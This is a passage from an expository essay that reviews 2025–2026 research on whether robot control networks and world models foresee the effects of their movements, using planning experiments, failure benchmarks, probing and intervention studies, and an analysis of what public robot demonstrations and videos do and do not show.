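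All these tests concern prediction. Those with matched settings, such as the clear and the blocked path, are also relevant to counterfactual prediction, because the correct forecast changes with the conditions. None of the tests can show whether the network could use its predictions for control, because it has no action to choose.

### Choosing a movement by its predicted result

A forecast can guide a choice of action only if it changes with the action. Hristov and colleagues tested this in three world models that take an action as input. They kept the observed outcome the same but gave each model the wrong action, such as a reversed one. The error rose in all three, so the forecasts did depend on the action. One of the three was LeWorldModel. Maes and colleagues (2026), who developed it, had found in *LeWorldModel* that its error consistently rose when an object jumped to a random place.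 But the models' errors also rose when Hristov and colleagues changed only the colours.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used such forecasts to control a robot. On top of the finished video network they trained a second one that also receives the arm's position and a movement command. The training used less than 62 hours of video of a teleoperated arm, with no record of what the task was or whether it succeeded. To set the robot a task, people give the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. The system then works as follows:

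1. It computes the representations of the current camera picture and of the goal picture.
2. It draws a large number of random sequences of movements.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the representation of the scene that would result.
4. It keeps the sequences whose predicted scenes are closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
5. The arm carries out only the first movement of the best sequence. Then the whole process starts again with a new picture.

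In symbols, the system looks for the movements a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖

where s is the arm's position, z the representation of the current picture, z_goal that of the goal picture, and P the predicted representation after T movements.

Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video, with ten trials per task in each. The arms reached a target position every time. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. They picked up the cup and put it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. This longer task went better than grasping alone, but people had done part of the planning for it by supplying two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination.

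The designers built the system to choose the arm's movements using its forecasts, so there is no need to infer from its behaviour that it uses them for control. But to reach a position, it mainly needs to predict where its own gripper will be after a movement of at most 13 centimetres. This probably explains how V-JEPA 2 can steer an arm despite its results on IntPhys 2.

The method also does not account for the significance of outcomes. It compares them only by how closely they resemble the goal picture, so a breaking glass matters only as a difference between two pictures, and only if the camera can see it.

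Forecasts can also be used to check the movements that a VLA proposes. *PhysReflect-VLA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds two networks for this purpose. One predicts the state that each proposed movement would produce, and the other infers, from the predicted change, the movement that would have caused it. If the inferred movement differs too much from the proposed one, the system rejects the proposal. When a movement turns out differently from the forecast, a language model writes a hint, such as to use less force, and the VLA makes new proposals.

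Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.4% over ordinary VLAs in trials on real robots, and both the check and the hints contributed to it. The gain is modest, but it comes from letting forecasts affect the movement. The check favours movements whose effects the networks can predict consistently, but predictable effects can be bad, such as a glass being swept off a shelf.

### Foreseeing how a robot will fail

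Developers also use world models to test control networks without a real robot. The control network receives a generated picture and chooses a movement, and the world model generates the next picture. If the world model is accurate, the network should succeed and fail in it as it would outside it. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks, using five control networks. They ran the simulator twice to measure how much results vary by chance.

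They distinguished failures of planning, such as reaching for the wrong object, from failures of execution, such as dropping the right one. They also recorded the stage at which each attempt went wrong. They then looked for small changes in an object's position, orientation or size that altered a network's success rate by at least 30 percentage points, and checked whether the world models predicted if the rate would rise or fall.

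| What the world model had to reproduce | The seven world models | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind of failure occurs (average error) | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| How the control networks differ in where they fail (correlation) | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Which of two positions is worse | 68.5% correct at best | 100% |
| Which of two orientations is worse | 59.0% correct at best | 95% |
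| Which of two sizes is worse | 75.8% correct at best | 100% |

The world model that best predicted which control networks succeed more often had a correlation of 0.60 for success but only 0.05 for where the networks fail (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none). In one task, putting blocks in order, a network failed in the simulator mostly while grasping the small block (66% of all attempts). In a world model called DreamDojo, the same network failed while grasping the block in only 6% of attempts and while placing it in 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to improve the wrong part of the movement.

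In another case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a network's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement and one predicted no change. The other two predicted a drop of just 20 percentage points.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues emphasise that 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change. Their selection of cases explains some of this apparent systematic bias towards optimism. They included only large changes, and when the true drop is close to the maximum, almost any error will be an understatement. The predictions that got the direction of change wrong are stronger evidence, because the direction should be easier to predict when the change is large.

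This is among the most direct tests of counterfactual prediction in robotics, since the world model must predict what would happen if the bottle stood differently. But it does not isolate knowledge of physics, because a generated picture that looks slightly unnatural could disrupt the control network even if the world model predicted the bottle's movement correctly.

### Whether learning to predict improves behaviour

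If learning to predict future scenes gives world-action models something that VLAs lack, the two should behave differently. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the models usually also start from different pretrained networks. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied only what two world-action models, FastWAM and ImageWAM, had to predict during training, then tested them on 1,506 of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus.

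| What the network learned to predict | FastWAM design | ImageWAM design |
|---|---|---|
| Movements only | 45.6% | 61.4% |
| Movements and future images | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| Movements and features of the current image | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Movements and features of future images | 55.6% | 80.0% |

"Features" are numbers that another network, which stays fixed, computes from an image. The third row is a control that gives the network extra training on images but is meant to leave out information about the future. This extra training did not help the FastWAM design. It produced nearly half of the total gain in the ImageWAM design, so only the rest can be due to information about the future. Including that information also raised success from 77.0% to 81.1% in a network built on a vision-language model. On a different benchmark of two-armed tasks, the best version of the FastWAM design was only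 0.2 points ahead of the original.

Learning to predict can therefore improve behaviour, at least in simulation. Yu and colleagues removed the prediction branch after training, so the result doesn't show that the robot predicts anything while it works. Their test varied how the scene looked and where things were, which leaves open whether these networks handle heavy or slippery objects better.

On harder tasks, world-action models have shown no such advantage. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested 13 systems on WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated household tasks such as collecting items from six rooms in a fixed order and fitting a cutting board into a narrow slot. Each attempt earns up to 100 points, with credit for partial progress. Three VLAs averaged 2.8, 8.1 and 8.8 points, and two world-action models averaged 3.8 and 6.8. The comparison is weak evidence about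 the value of prediction, because the scores are all low and the networks differ in their training and sometimes in the robots they control.

The other eight systems were vision-language models that chose the robot's targets and motions and left the execution to a conventional controller. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 28.6 points and 13 completed tasks. Seven of the 60 tasks depended mainly on foreseeing the consequences of actions, such as which stacking order would keep a stack from falling. Only GPT-6.1-Sol completed any of these. It built a stable tower of three objects, but did not do so again when Zhou, Li and Wang repeated the test with a different random seed.

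### Saying what could go wrong

Vision-language models can also state a forecast in words, and some benchmarks test them on questions about harm. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which first appeared in 2025, present situations, some based on hospital records of injuries, and test whether models can identify which actions would be unsafe or undesirable. SafeAgentBench (2024) gives planners 750 tasks in a simulated home, some dangerous and some harmless, and records whether they refuse the dangerous ones. The first planners tested refused at most about a tenth of the dangerous tasks that were described in detail, though the language models they used are now old.

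Such questions test prediction in words. They also come closer to testing a grasp of significance than the video tests do, because the answer depends on who could get hurt. But a planner could take shortcuts here too, such as refusing every request that mentions a knife, so a good benchmark needs harmless tasks with knives. Questions about a hazard that no single word indicates, such as a full glass on a shelf above a cot, are more revealing.

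Butter-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, tests whether language models can act on what they know about a situation. The models controlled a real robot vacuum cleaner and were asked to deliver butter in an office. The tasks tested whether they could find things, plan a route and notice when somebody had taken the butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people averaged 95%. The robot only had to drive around, so difficulty handling objects does not explain the gap. The benchmark provides little evidence about whether a model foresees harm.

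WorldLeague allows a comparison between describing and doing, because Zhou, Li and Wang questioned the vision-language models after each attempt about the scene and what had happened in it. The models answered every question correctly in 347 of 480 attempts, but made no progress on the task in 71.8% of those. The rate was similar across all attempts, 76.3% of which made no progress. These percentages imply that the models made some progress in 28% of the attempts they described perfectly and in 12% of the others, so correct answers were only loosely associated with progress.

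Most of these questions were about the present or the past, so a model could answer them without predicting anything. GPT-6.1-Sol, for instance, correctly reported that its own attempt at one task had produced no valid result. In the tower task, it stacked the objects successfully but then gave the wrong answer about which order would be most stable.

A robot's movements can fail to match its planner's words for several reasons. The planner may reason that the glass is full and needs slow handling, yet pass down only the command "put the glass on the shelf", so the controller never receives the warning. Even if the planner does pass it on, a VLA may still move the robot at the speed learned from demonstrations or, as in Fang's trials, carry out a practised task instead of the requested one.

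Even a planner that selects each motion itself can fail to turn the information it has into a workable command. When Zhou, Li and Wang gave GPT-6.1-Sol ready-made skills for grasping, it aimed 30 of 52 grasps at objects that were out of reach. Another model, Jev-1.14.0, completed 95% of the motions it started, but the only task counted as a success was one whose goal was already met at the start. In WorldLeague, as in a kitchen, the scene can also change while the model is still computing its next command, so a forecast may be out of date by the time the robot moves.

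A tester can check whether a particular robot's predictions affect its movement by varying the reason for caution and measuring how the robot moves. For example, the arm carries a full glass and then an empty one, while the tester records the planner's output and the gripper's speed. If the planner predicts a spill only when the glass is full, its predictions are correct. If the gripper moves in exactly the same way both times, the predictions played no part in controlling it.

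## Evidence from inside robot control networks

Suppose a robot's gripper moves at the same speed whether its glass is full or empty. The control network may not represent that the glass is full, or it may represent this without the information affecting the movement. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but the repair would be different. Successes can be ambiguous too, as Block's table machine showed. Engineers can inspect the processing in a real network by recording every number it computes, and they can even change the numbers while the robot is moving. Researchers who did this found several networks that contained information the robot needed but did not act on.

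### How a linear probe works

A control network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous one into new numbers, called activations. Nobody has assigned these numbers a meaning, so researchers check whether they can read a known quantity from them. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, wanted to know whether the activations of π0.5 reveal how far the robot has got with its task. They proceeded as follows:

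1. They fed 300 recordings of successful attempts at six simulated tasks through the network and stored its activations at every moment.
2. They labelled each moment with the share of the attempt that remained, 1 − t/T, where t is the time elapsed and T the length of the whole attempt.
3. They fitted a linear function, w·z + b, to most of these data, where z is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. This function is the probe. The network itself stays as it was.
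4. They applied the probe to 600 new attempts, half of which had failed.

A monitor raises an alarm if the probe's estimate falls too far behind the progress of a typical successful attempt. When Bhardwaj and colleagues compared a failed attempt with a successful one, the failed attempt had the higher alarm score about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on a real robot, versus 50% for guessing.

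The monitor uses this information, but π0.5 may not. A probe can draw on anything in the activations, while the later layers may use little of it. Some of the information may also be left over from the input. A camera image of a glass halfway to the shelf already shows how far the robot has got, so the activations probably retain some trace of that.

Probes also need controls. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples, so it has to work on new cases. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also fitting the same kind of probe to arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as easily, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Testers can also fit a probe to the raw input, or to the network before robot training, to find out what the training added.

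### The right word and the wrong object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used probes in *Encoded but Not in Control* to investigate a failure that LIBERO-CF had already exposed, in which networks carry out the familiar task in a scene when the instruction asks for a different one. The researchers left the scene unchanged and replaced only the object's name in the instruction, for example changing "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to ask for the milk, which was visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They counted a robot as having "gone for" an object if it clearly approached or tried to handle it.

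| Network | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
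| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Each simulated scene contained six objects, so a robot that picked at random would have gone for the requested one about 17% of the time. All four networks did worse. Learning to predict future images evidently did not teach the world-action models to act on the instruction.

The words did affect the networks. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate at the original tasks in these simulated scenes fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO's Goal suite, where the picture does not show which task to do, the success rates of all four networks fell from at least 97% to 12% or less.

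Jiang and colleagues also passed the activations of intermediate layers through each network's output stage, which gives a rough idea of the movement forming there. Naming a different object in the scene generally changed these provisional movements more than naming an absent one. They used only one successful attempt per network, and they measured how much the movement changed, not whether it changed toward the milk.

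Probes could identify the requested object from the activations that π0.5 and GR00T compute at the positions of the instruction's words. Their accuracy was essentially perfect on cases held back for testing, both in simulation and for the real scenes, before and after fine-tuning. The robots therefore took the ketchup even though the request for milk was still present in their networks.

A plain list of the words in the instruction would have allowed the same accuracy, because the word "milk" was part of the input at exactly those positions, every instruction had the same form, and there were only ten possible objects in simulation and six in the real scenes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the probe doesn't show that the network had connected the word with the right object in the picture.

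A second set of probes is more informative. They identified the scene from the same activations, again almost perfectly. The instruction doesn't say which scene the robot is in, so information from the picture must have reached the positions of the words. Fine-tuning appears to have made this information more prominent there. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations were similar for the same object in different scenes. Afterwards, activations in the middle layers were similar for different objects in the same scene, as one would expect if each training scene comes with only one task.

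Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the movement. These networks pass information between positions by a mechanism called attention, in which each position receives a weighted sum of numbers from others. For each input position j, they added up everything it passes to the positions where the network computes the movement. If e_j is that total and ‖e_j‖ its size, the position's share is

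s_j = ‖e_j‖ / Σ ‖e_k‖

where the sum runs over all the positions. In π0.5, the instruction's share was between 25.6% and 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of two-armed tasks. In GR00T it ranged from about 12% to 23.4%. In one example, the researchers changed "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", but attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped.

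They do not claim that this explains the failure, and the shares alone are weak evidence. A single word might need only a small contribution to change the choice between two objects. The words could also affect the movement indirectly, by changing the activations at the picture's positions.

### Blocking, erasing and replacing activations

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its internal state and watch whether its behaviour changes. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked some of the routes by which information travels through π0.5. This network first processes the picture and the words together, so that each can influence the other, and then uses the results to generate a movement. The researchers could block this mixing, or the second stage's direct access to the words or to the picture. They ran 200 attempts per suite for each condition.

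| What they blocked in π0.5 | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Direct access to the words | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 39.0% |
| Direct access to the picture | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixing of picture and words | 11.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixing, and direct access to the words | 10.5% | 46.0% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% of attempts without direct access to the words. Yet Fang and colleagues had found that it succeeds in only about 10% of attempts there when it receives no instruction. The instruction must therefore have influenced the movement through the activations for the picture. When Shi and colleagues blocked the mixing, success fell to 11.5%. The attention shares do not measure this indirect route, so they may understate how much the instruction matters.

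The Long suite shows how blocking can mislead. π0.5 never succeeded when Shi and colleagues blocked only the mixing, but it succeeded in 71.5% of attempts when they also blocked direct access to the words. Missing information can't explain the total failure, because the network did much better with even less information. Words processed in isolation probably produced unfamiliar activations, which disrupted the movement as long as the network could use them. Shi and colleagues caution that blocking tests only whether a route is necessary under that intervention. The result doesn't hold for all VLAs, since OpenVLA failed in every attempt without direct access to the words.

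Erasing one kind of information is more selective than blocking a whole route. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used erasure in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* to test whether FastWAM, which stops generating future images after training, still uses what it learned about the future. They compared it with an otherwise identical network trained only on movements. Probes could decode the coming change in the scene better from FastWAM, especially from its deeper layers.

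They then looked for the directions in the activations that carry this information, leaving out anything that the robot's own position and movement could explain. They erased these directions from the features that the movement generator receives. FastWAM's movements changed about as much as when they erased random directions, and less than when they only redrew the random noise from which the network generates each movement. FastWAM therefore seems to contain a forecast that hardly guides the arm. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they erased the information from only four neighbouring layers at a time, and the generator could have got it from other layers.

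Wang and colleagues then built RelayWAM, which has extra layers that pass information about the future to the movement generator. The same erasure markedly changed RelayWAM's movements. RelayWAM succeeded in 72.0% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 51.5% for FastWAM. Training on future prediction added 15.6 percentage points with the extra layers but only 5.2 without them. A higher success rate alone could have many causes, but together with the erasure result it is fairly good evidence that RelayWAM uses information about the future to control its movements.

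In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a network's activations during one task, then substituted them for its activations while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. The effect was much weaker in two other networks, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

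With the intervention, π0.5 carried out the recorded task on a real arm in all 26 trials when switching from one task to the other, and in 18 of 26 in the opposite direction. Without the intervention, it never did. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there.

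Grant and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the network stores movements tied to fixed places, and that this is why it fails after small changes of position. They replaced activations at the end of an 18-layer movement generator, when the network has almost finished computing the movement. Any controller would repeat an old movement if someone overwrote its nearly finished command with an old one, however well it had taken account of the original scene. Without the intervention, the same network guided the robot to the displaced object.

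In a more revealing experiment, they gave π0.5 an empty instruction, and it succeeded in 6% of attempts on the Goal suite. Its success rate rose to 80% when they inserted activations that its vision-language part had produced earlier with the proper instruction. In four of the five VLAs they tested, changing the activations only at the positions of the instruction was enough to restore the choice of task. Using activations from the wrong task did not restore it.

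Information about the goal can therefore direct the movement, but it often does not when a familiar scene suggests another task. It may also fail to do so when the form of the instruction changes. When π0.5 was told not to carry out a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts, although a probe could distinguish the different kinds of instruction with more than 99% accuracy.

### Decoding what a movement would do

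Counterfactual prediction is harder to find with a probe, because the forecast has to change with the candidate movement. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for it in OpenVLA-OFT during a simulated task with two mugs. At 404 moments they tried out 32 short movements from the same starting situation and recorded where the mugs ended up. They then fitted a probe of the form

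predicted outcome = λ(x) · γ(u)

where λ(x) is the network's list of activations in situation x, and γ(u) is a list of weights that depends on the candidate movement u. An ordinary probe has the same weights whatever the robot is about to do.

On new attempts, the probe accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in how far the mugs moved. A simpler probe, which assumed that a given movement always has the same effect, accounted for 80% to 95%. The difference makes sense because raising the gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it.

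Jeong and colleagues go too far in concluding that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects. The activations may encode only where the gripper and mugs are and whether the gripper holds one. The probe could have learned the rest from the recorded outcomes, including that a held mug rises with the gripper. The network would then contain the inputs to a counterfactual prediction without ever combining them to make one. In any case, OpenVLA-OFT produces a single movement and doesn't receive alternatives to compare.

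They also tried to steer the robot by adding to its activations, for example to make it lift a mug higher. Adding the probe's own weights achieved at most about three quarters of the possible effect, and often much less. Adding the direction that best revealed a mug's current position often moved the mug the wrong way. To steer reliably, they had to account for how the network's output stage turns activations into movements. The outcome then shifted steadily in the intended direction in 138 of 140 test situations. The typical shift was about a centimetre, compared with less than two millimetres for random changes.

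Over 2.4 seconds, steering could bring the gripper to within 9 centimetres of the white mug or keep it 20 centimetres away, compared with 11.8 centimetres without steering. Jeong and colleagues rightly stress that being able to decode a quantity does not mean being able to control it. Their steering shows that people can use the probe's forecasts to control the robot. Testing whether the network itself uses such forecasts would require erasing the relevant information and checking whether the network then produces different movements, as Wang and colleagues did with FastWAM.

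### Does an internal state mean anything?

If erasing a forecast changes a robot's movement while erasing random directions does not, the forecast is helping to control the robot. Behaviour alone can rarely show this. Such an erasure test also provides the kind of evidence that Block's argument calls for.

Whether the internal state means "milk" or "spill" is a separate question. If meaning is a matter of causes and effects, as in the argument for Harnad's robot, interventions test part of what meaning requires. Searle would not accept that account of meaning. An observer of his Chinese Room could work out which slip of paper corresponds to the hamburger (a successful probe) and change the room's answer by swapping that slip for another (a successful intervention), but the man in the room would still understand no Chinese.

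The same limit applies to evidence that a robot grasps the significance of a situation. Researchers might one day find activations that respond to a child beneath a shelf, and show that the arm slows down because of them. This would be much better evidence of sensitivity to danger than a single careful movement, but it would not persuade Froese and Ziemke that the child's safety matters to the arm.

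These methods also require access to the network's activations. The researchers worked with networks they could download or train themselves. A household that buys a robot, or watches a company's video of one, can usually observe only its behaviour.

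## Public demonstrations and developers' claims

Most people see robots' behaviour only in live shows or company videos. The most spectacular displays of 2026 were acrobatics and sprints, which provide little evidence that a robot foresees the results of its actions. Slower, clumsier handling of socks and peanut butter provides more evidence, but only if viewers also know how often the robot failed, who was controlling it and how its developers trained it.

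### Why dancing is easier than laundry

In February 2026, robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts, including jumps and backflips, with human dancers at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing. Robots in the 2025 show had walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). In August, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds, and the fastest robot at the 2025 games needed more than 20. The Associated Press's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) dates Tiangong Ultra's run to 26 August, the last day of the games, and the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) gives the same time for the final. Some reports give 8.86 seconds, which was the previous day's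 record.

Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". The floor pushes back against the robot's feet, but it stays flat, hard and in place whatever the robot does. To land a backflip, a robot has to control its own body, and its engineers know the length and weight of every limb. They can also plan the whole routine in advance. A robot can therefore dance well by repeating set movements with small corrections for balance, so dancing well is weak evidence that it predicts anything beyond its own motion.

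Handling objects is harder because a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently to being lifted. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung gives the example of a T-shirt. When a robot picks up one corner, the rest of the shirt moves, and the right next movement depends on how it moved. A robot can't fold crumpled shirts by replaying one recorded set of movements, though it might manage by reacting to each new camera image without predicting what the shirt will do. Fung writes that no robot yet reliably handles the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket to ironing.

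The games also included events of this kind. In one, robots had 30 minutes to charge three vehicles, which included unplugging the connectors and later putting them back. In another, many robots worked on their own to arrange nameplates, print documents and shred paper. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers such events more revealing than the sprints. A cable may lie at the wrong angle or a package may shift, and the robot has to notice this and recover without help. One humanoid also played tennis against a person, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. Tennis is better evidence of prediction than any sprint time, because a player has to start moving before the ball arrives and no two shots are quite alike.

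### Fifteen household tasks

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged developers to get robots to do 15 household tasks. He chose tasks that he thought robots could not learn from teleoperated demonstrations. The person controlling the robot usually feels no force from its wrists and no touch from its fingers, and can do little more with the hand than open and close it. From videos, Holson guessed that robots were accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding towels, but he expected using a key or spreading peanut butter to require more precision.

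To win a medal, a developer had to submit an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took.

Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented "initial solutions" to most of the tasks on the list. The company had fine-tuned its latest VLA, based on π0.6, on demonstrations of each one.

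| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door (done) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (done) | Turn a sock inside out (done) | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (done) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (done) | Unlock a door with a key (done) |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog poop bag (done) | Peel an orange |
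| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (done) | Clean peanut butter off its own hand (done) | Wash a greasy pan (done) |

That makes ten tasks. Some reports say eleven because the robot also peeled an orange, but it broke the rules by using a tool, and Physical Intelligence did not count that task. The company says its gripper could not peel an orange unaided or fit inside a shirt sleeve. The company also made the key task easier by letting the robot pick the key up from a table, whereas Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into its hand. Two other teams claimed the round-knob door and the rolled socks.

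The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. Understanding AI reports that the sock task needed about eight hours and 176 successful demonstrations, and that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model without π0.6's earlier training on robots. It never succeeded at the tasks, and its average progress was 9%. Something useful therefore carried over from π0.6's earlier robot training, which is evidence against the idea that π0.6 merely memorised a few hours of recordings for each task. What carried over could have been knowledge of how cloth and butter behave, or only practice in moving the arms and grippers smoothly. Fine-tuning a network first trained on the same arms moving through empty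 air would help to show which.

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He told *Scientific American* ("He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots") that he had wrongly assumed spreading butter and turning keys would require force sensors, which Physical Intelligence's robots don't have. Their wrist cameras can show the knife bending and the bread giving way, and he believes the network estimates the force from that. Video of the contact can reveal such forces, though Chen, Manchester and Chen are right that a still image doesn't. A robot using that video may still only be reacting to the bread as it squashes, without having predicted that it would.

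Holson also warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He estimated that each step towards more general skill takes about ten times as much data.

### The harder list

In January 2026 Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting on a duvet cover, turning to page 67 of a paperback, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Three of the original tasks were still open: the self-closing push door, the dress shirt and the orange. The key task was also still open in its strict, one-handed form.

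About a week after the August games, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any task on the new list. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Make Beds, Move Luggage in China's Latest Work Test* reports that humanoids made beds in a Chinese work test that month, but Holson's version of the task calls for two sheets, a comforter, decorative pillows and an uncut video.

In one of the new tasks, the robot has to remove a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. The task responds to a complaint from readers that the robots' cleaning was "performative", a matter of waving a sponge around. A network that copies demonstrators could learn the wiping motion without learning to continue until the counter is clean. If a tester also varied the size and location of the spill, success would be fairly good evidence that the robot adjusts its wiping to how clean the counter is.

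### What a video leaves out

A published video usually shows a success, and a company can choose which one. Suppose that one robot folds a shirt in 95% of attempts and another in only 10%. If a company announces a single attempt beforehand and shows it whatever happens, a success multiplies the odds that we are watching the reliable robot by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If it films 20 attempts and publishes the best, the unreliable robot will supply a success with probability

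1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

while the reliable one will practically always do so. The published success then multiplies the odds by only about 1.14. An uncut video rules out splicing different attempts together, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the company can still pick the attempt. Physical Intelligence's success rate of 52% tells viewers much more than its videos do.

Speeding up a video can also hide how slow a robot is. In January, Holson dropped his rule that videos must be in real time, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to post them at normal speed.

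Viewers also need to know whether a person was controlling the robot. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at the unveiling of the Cybercab, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that Optimus was "not a canned video". According to Understanding AI, it is pretty clear that people were controlling the robots remotely. If so, guests saw evidence of what the robots' bodies could do, but the operators decided when to stop pouring. When 1X began selling its household robot NEO in 2025, the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern reported that a person had operated it remotely throughout her demonstration.

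Watching a robot move is often not enough to tell whether a person is controlling it. Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids in April 2026 had a remote-controlled category as well as robots that navigated autonomously. China Daily (2026) reported that a robot called Flash had won using autonomous navigation. The photograph next to the report showed a remote-controlled robot with the same name. People and software can also share control. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence praises its newer models partly because they mean "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". A success rate for such a robot is hard to interpret unless the company states how often people stepped in.

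Finally, a video rarely shows the training. The robot that turned a sock inside out had 176 demonstrations with socks, and its video contains no gloves. If a person turned a sock inside out, we would expect her to be able to do the same with a glove. Understanding AI describes a Galbot robot that took boxes off shelves in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse. Galbot had to retrain it for every new item, but a visitor on any given day would have seen it pick up everything it was asked to.

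### From one performance to general competence

After a robot beat the human half-marathon record, Rodney Brooks, who built the robots without world models, told Scientific American that seeing a machine do one thing well "fools us" into crediting it with "the same general competence as a human".

Inferring other abilities from one impressive skill works well with people. Somebody who sprints 100 metres in under ten seconds can almost certainly also stop, walk round a bench and carry a glass of water, because human abilities tend to develop together. At the games, several of the robot runners, including the champion, crossed the finish line and crashed into a padded barrier. Sparks flew from some of them, staff used fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. Their engineers may have cared only about the time and never tried to teach them to brake, but even then, the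 robots' sprinting was not evidence that they could stop.

A robot's abilities depend on what its developers trained or programmed it to do, so abilities that go together in people can be separate in robots. Apollo, for example, unscrewed light bulbs far more reliably than it screwed them in. Brooks's point means that people have to test robots to learn which of their abilities go together, since experience with people is no guide. It doesn't imply that machines can't have general competence.

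Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, including him, are not very good at judging what is impressive in robotics. Acrobatics that very few people can perform may be easier for a robot than picking up a can of Coke.

### Growing claims, unchanged tests

Developers' own descriptions may encourage the mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that the field has undergone "narrative drift", in which researchers carry over the interpretation of rising scores from one system to the next and strengthen it each time. They compare five systems, each built on a pretrained vision-language model. The table lists their summaries of the developers' claims in order of publication.

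| System | Published | Claim, as Chen and colleagues summarise it |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 2023 | Knowledge from the web transfers to robot control |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | The network's control of movement is robust and generalises |
| π0 | October 2024 | The network inherits reasoning and problem-solving ability |
| OpenVLA-OFT | February 2025 | Generalising about meaning supports physical execution |
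| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | A stronger vision-language model improves adaptation in physical tasks |

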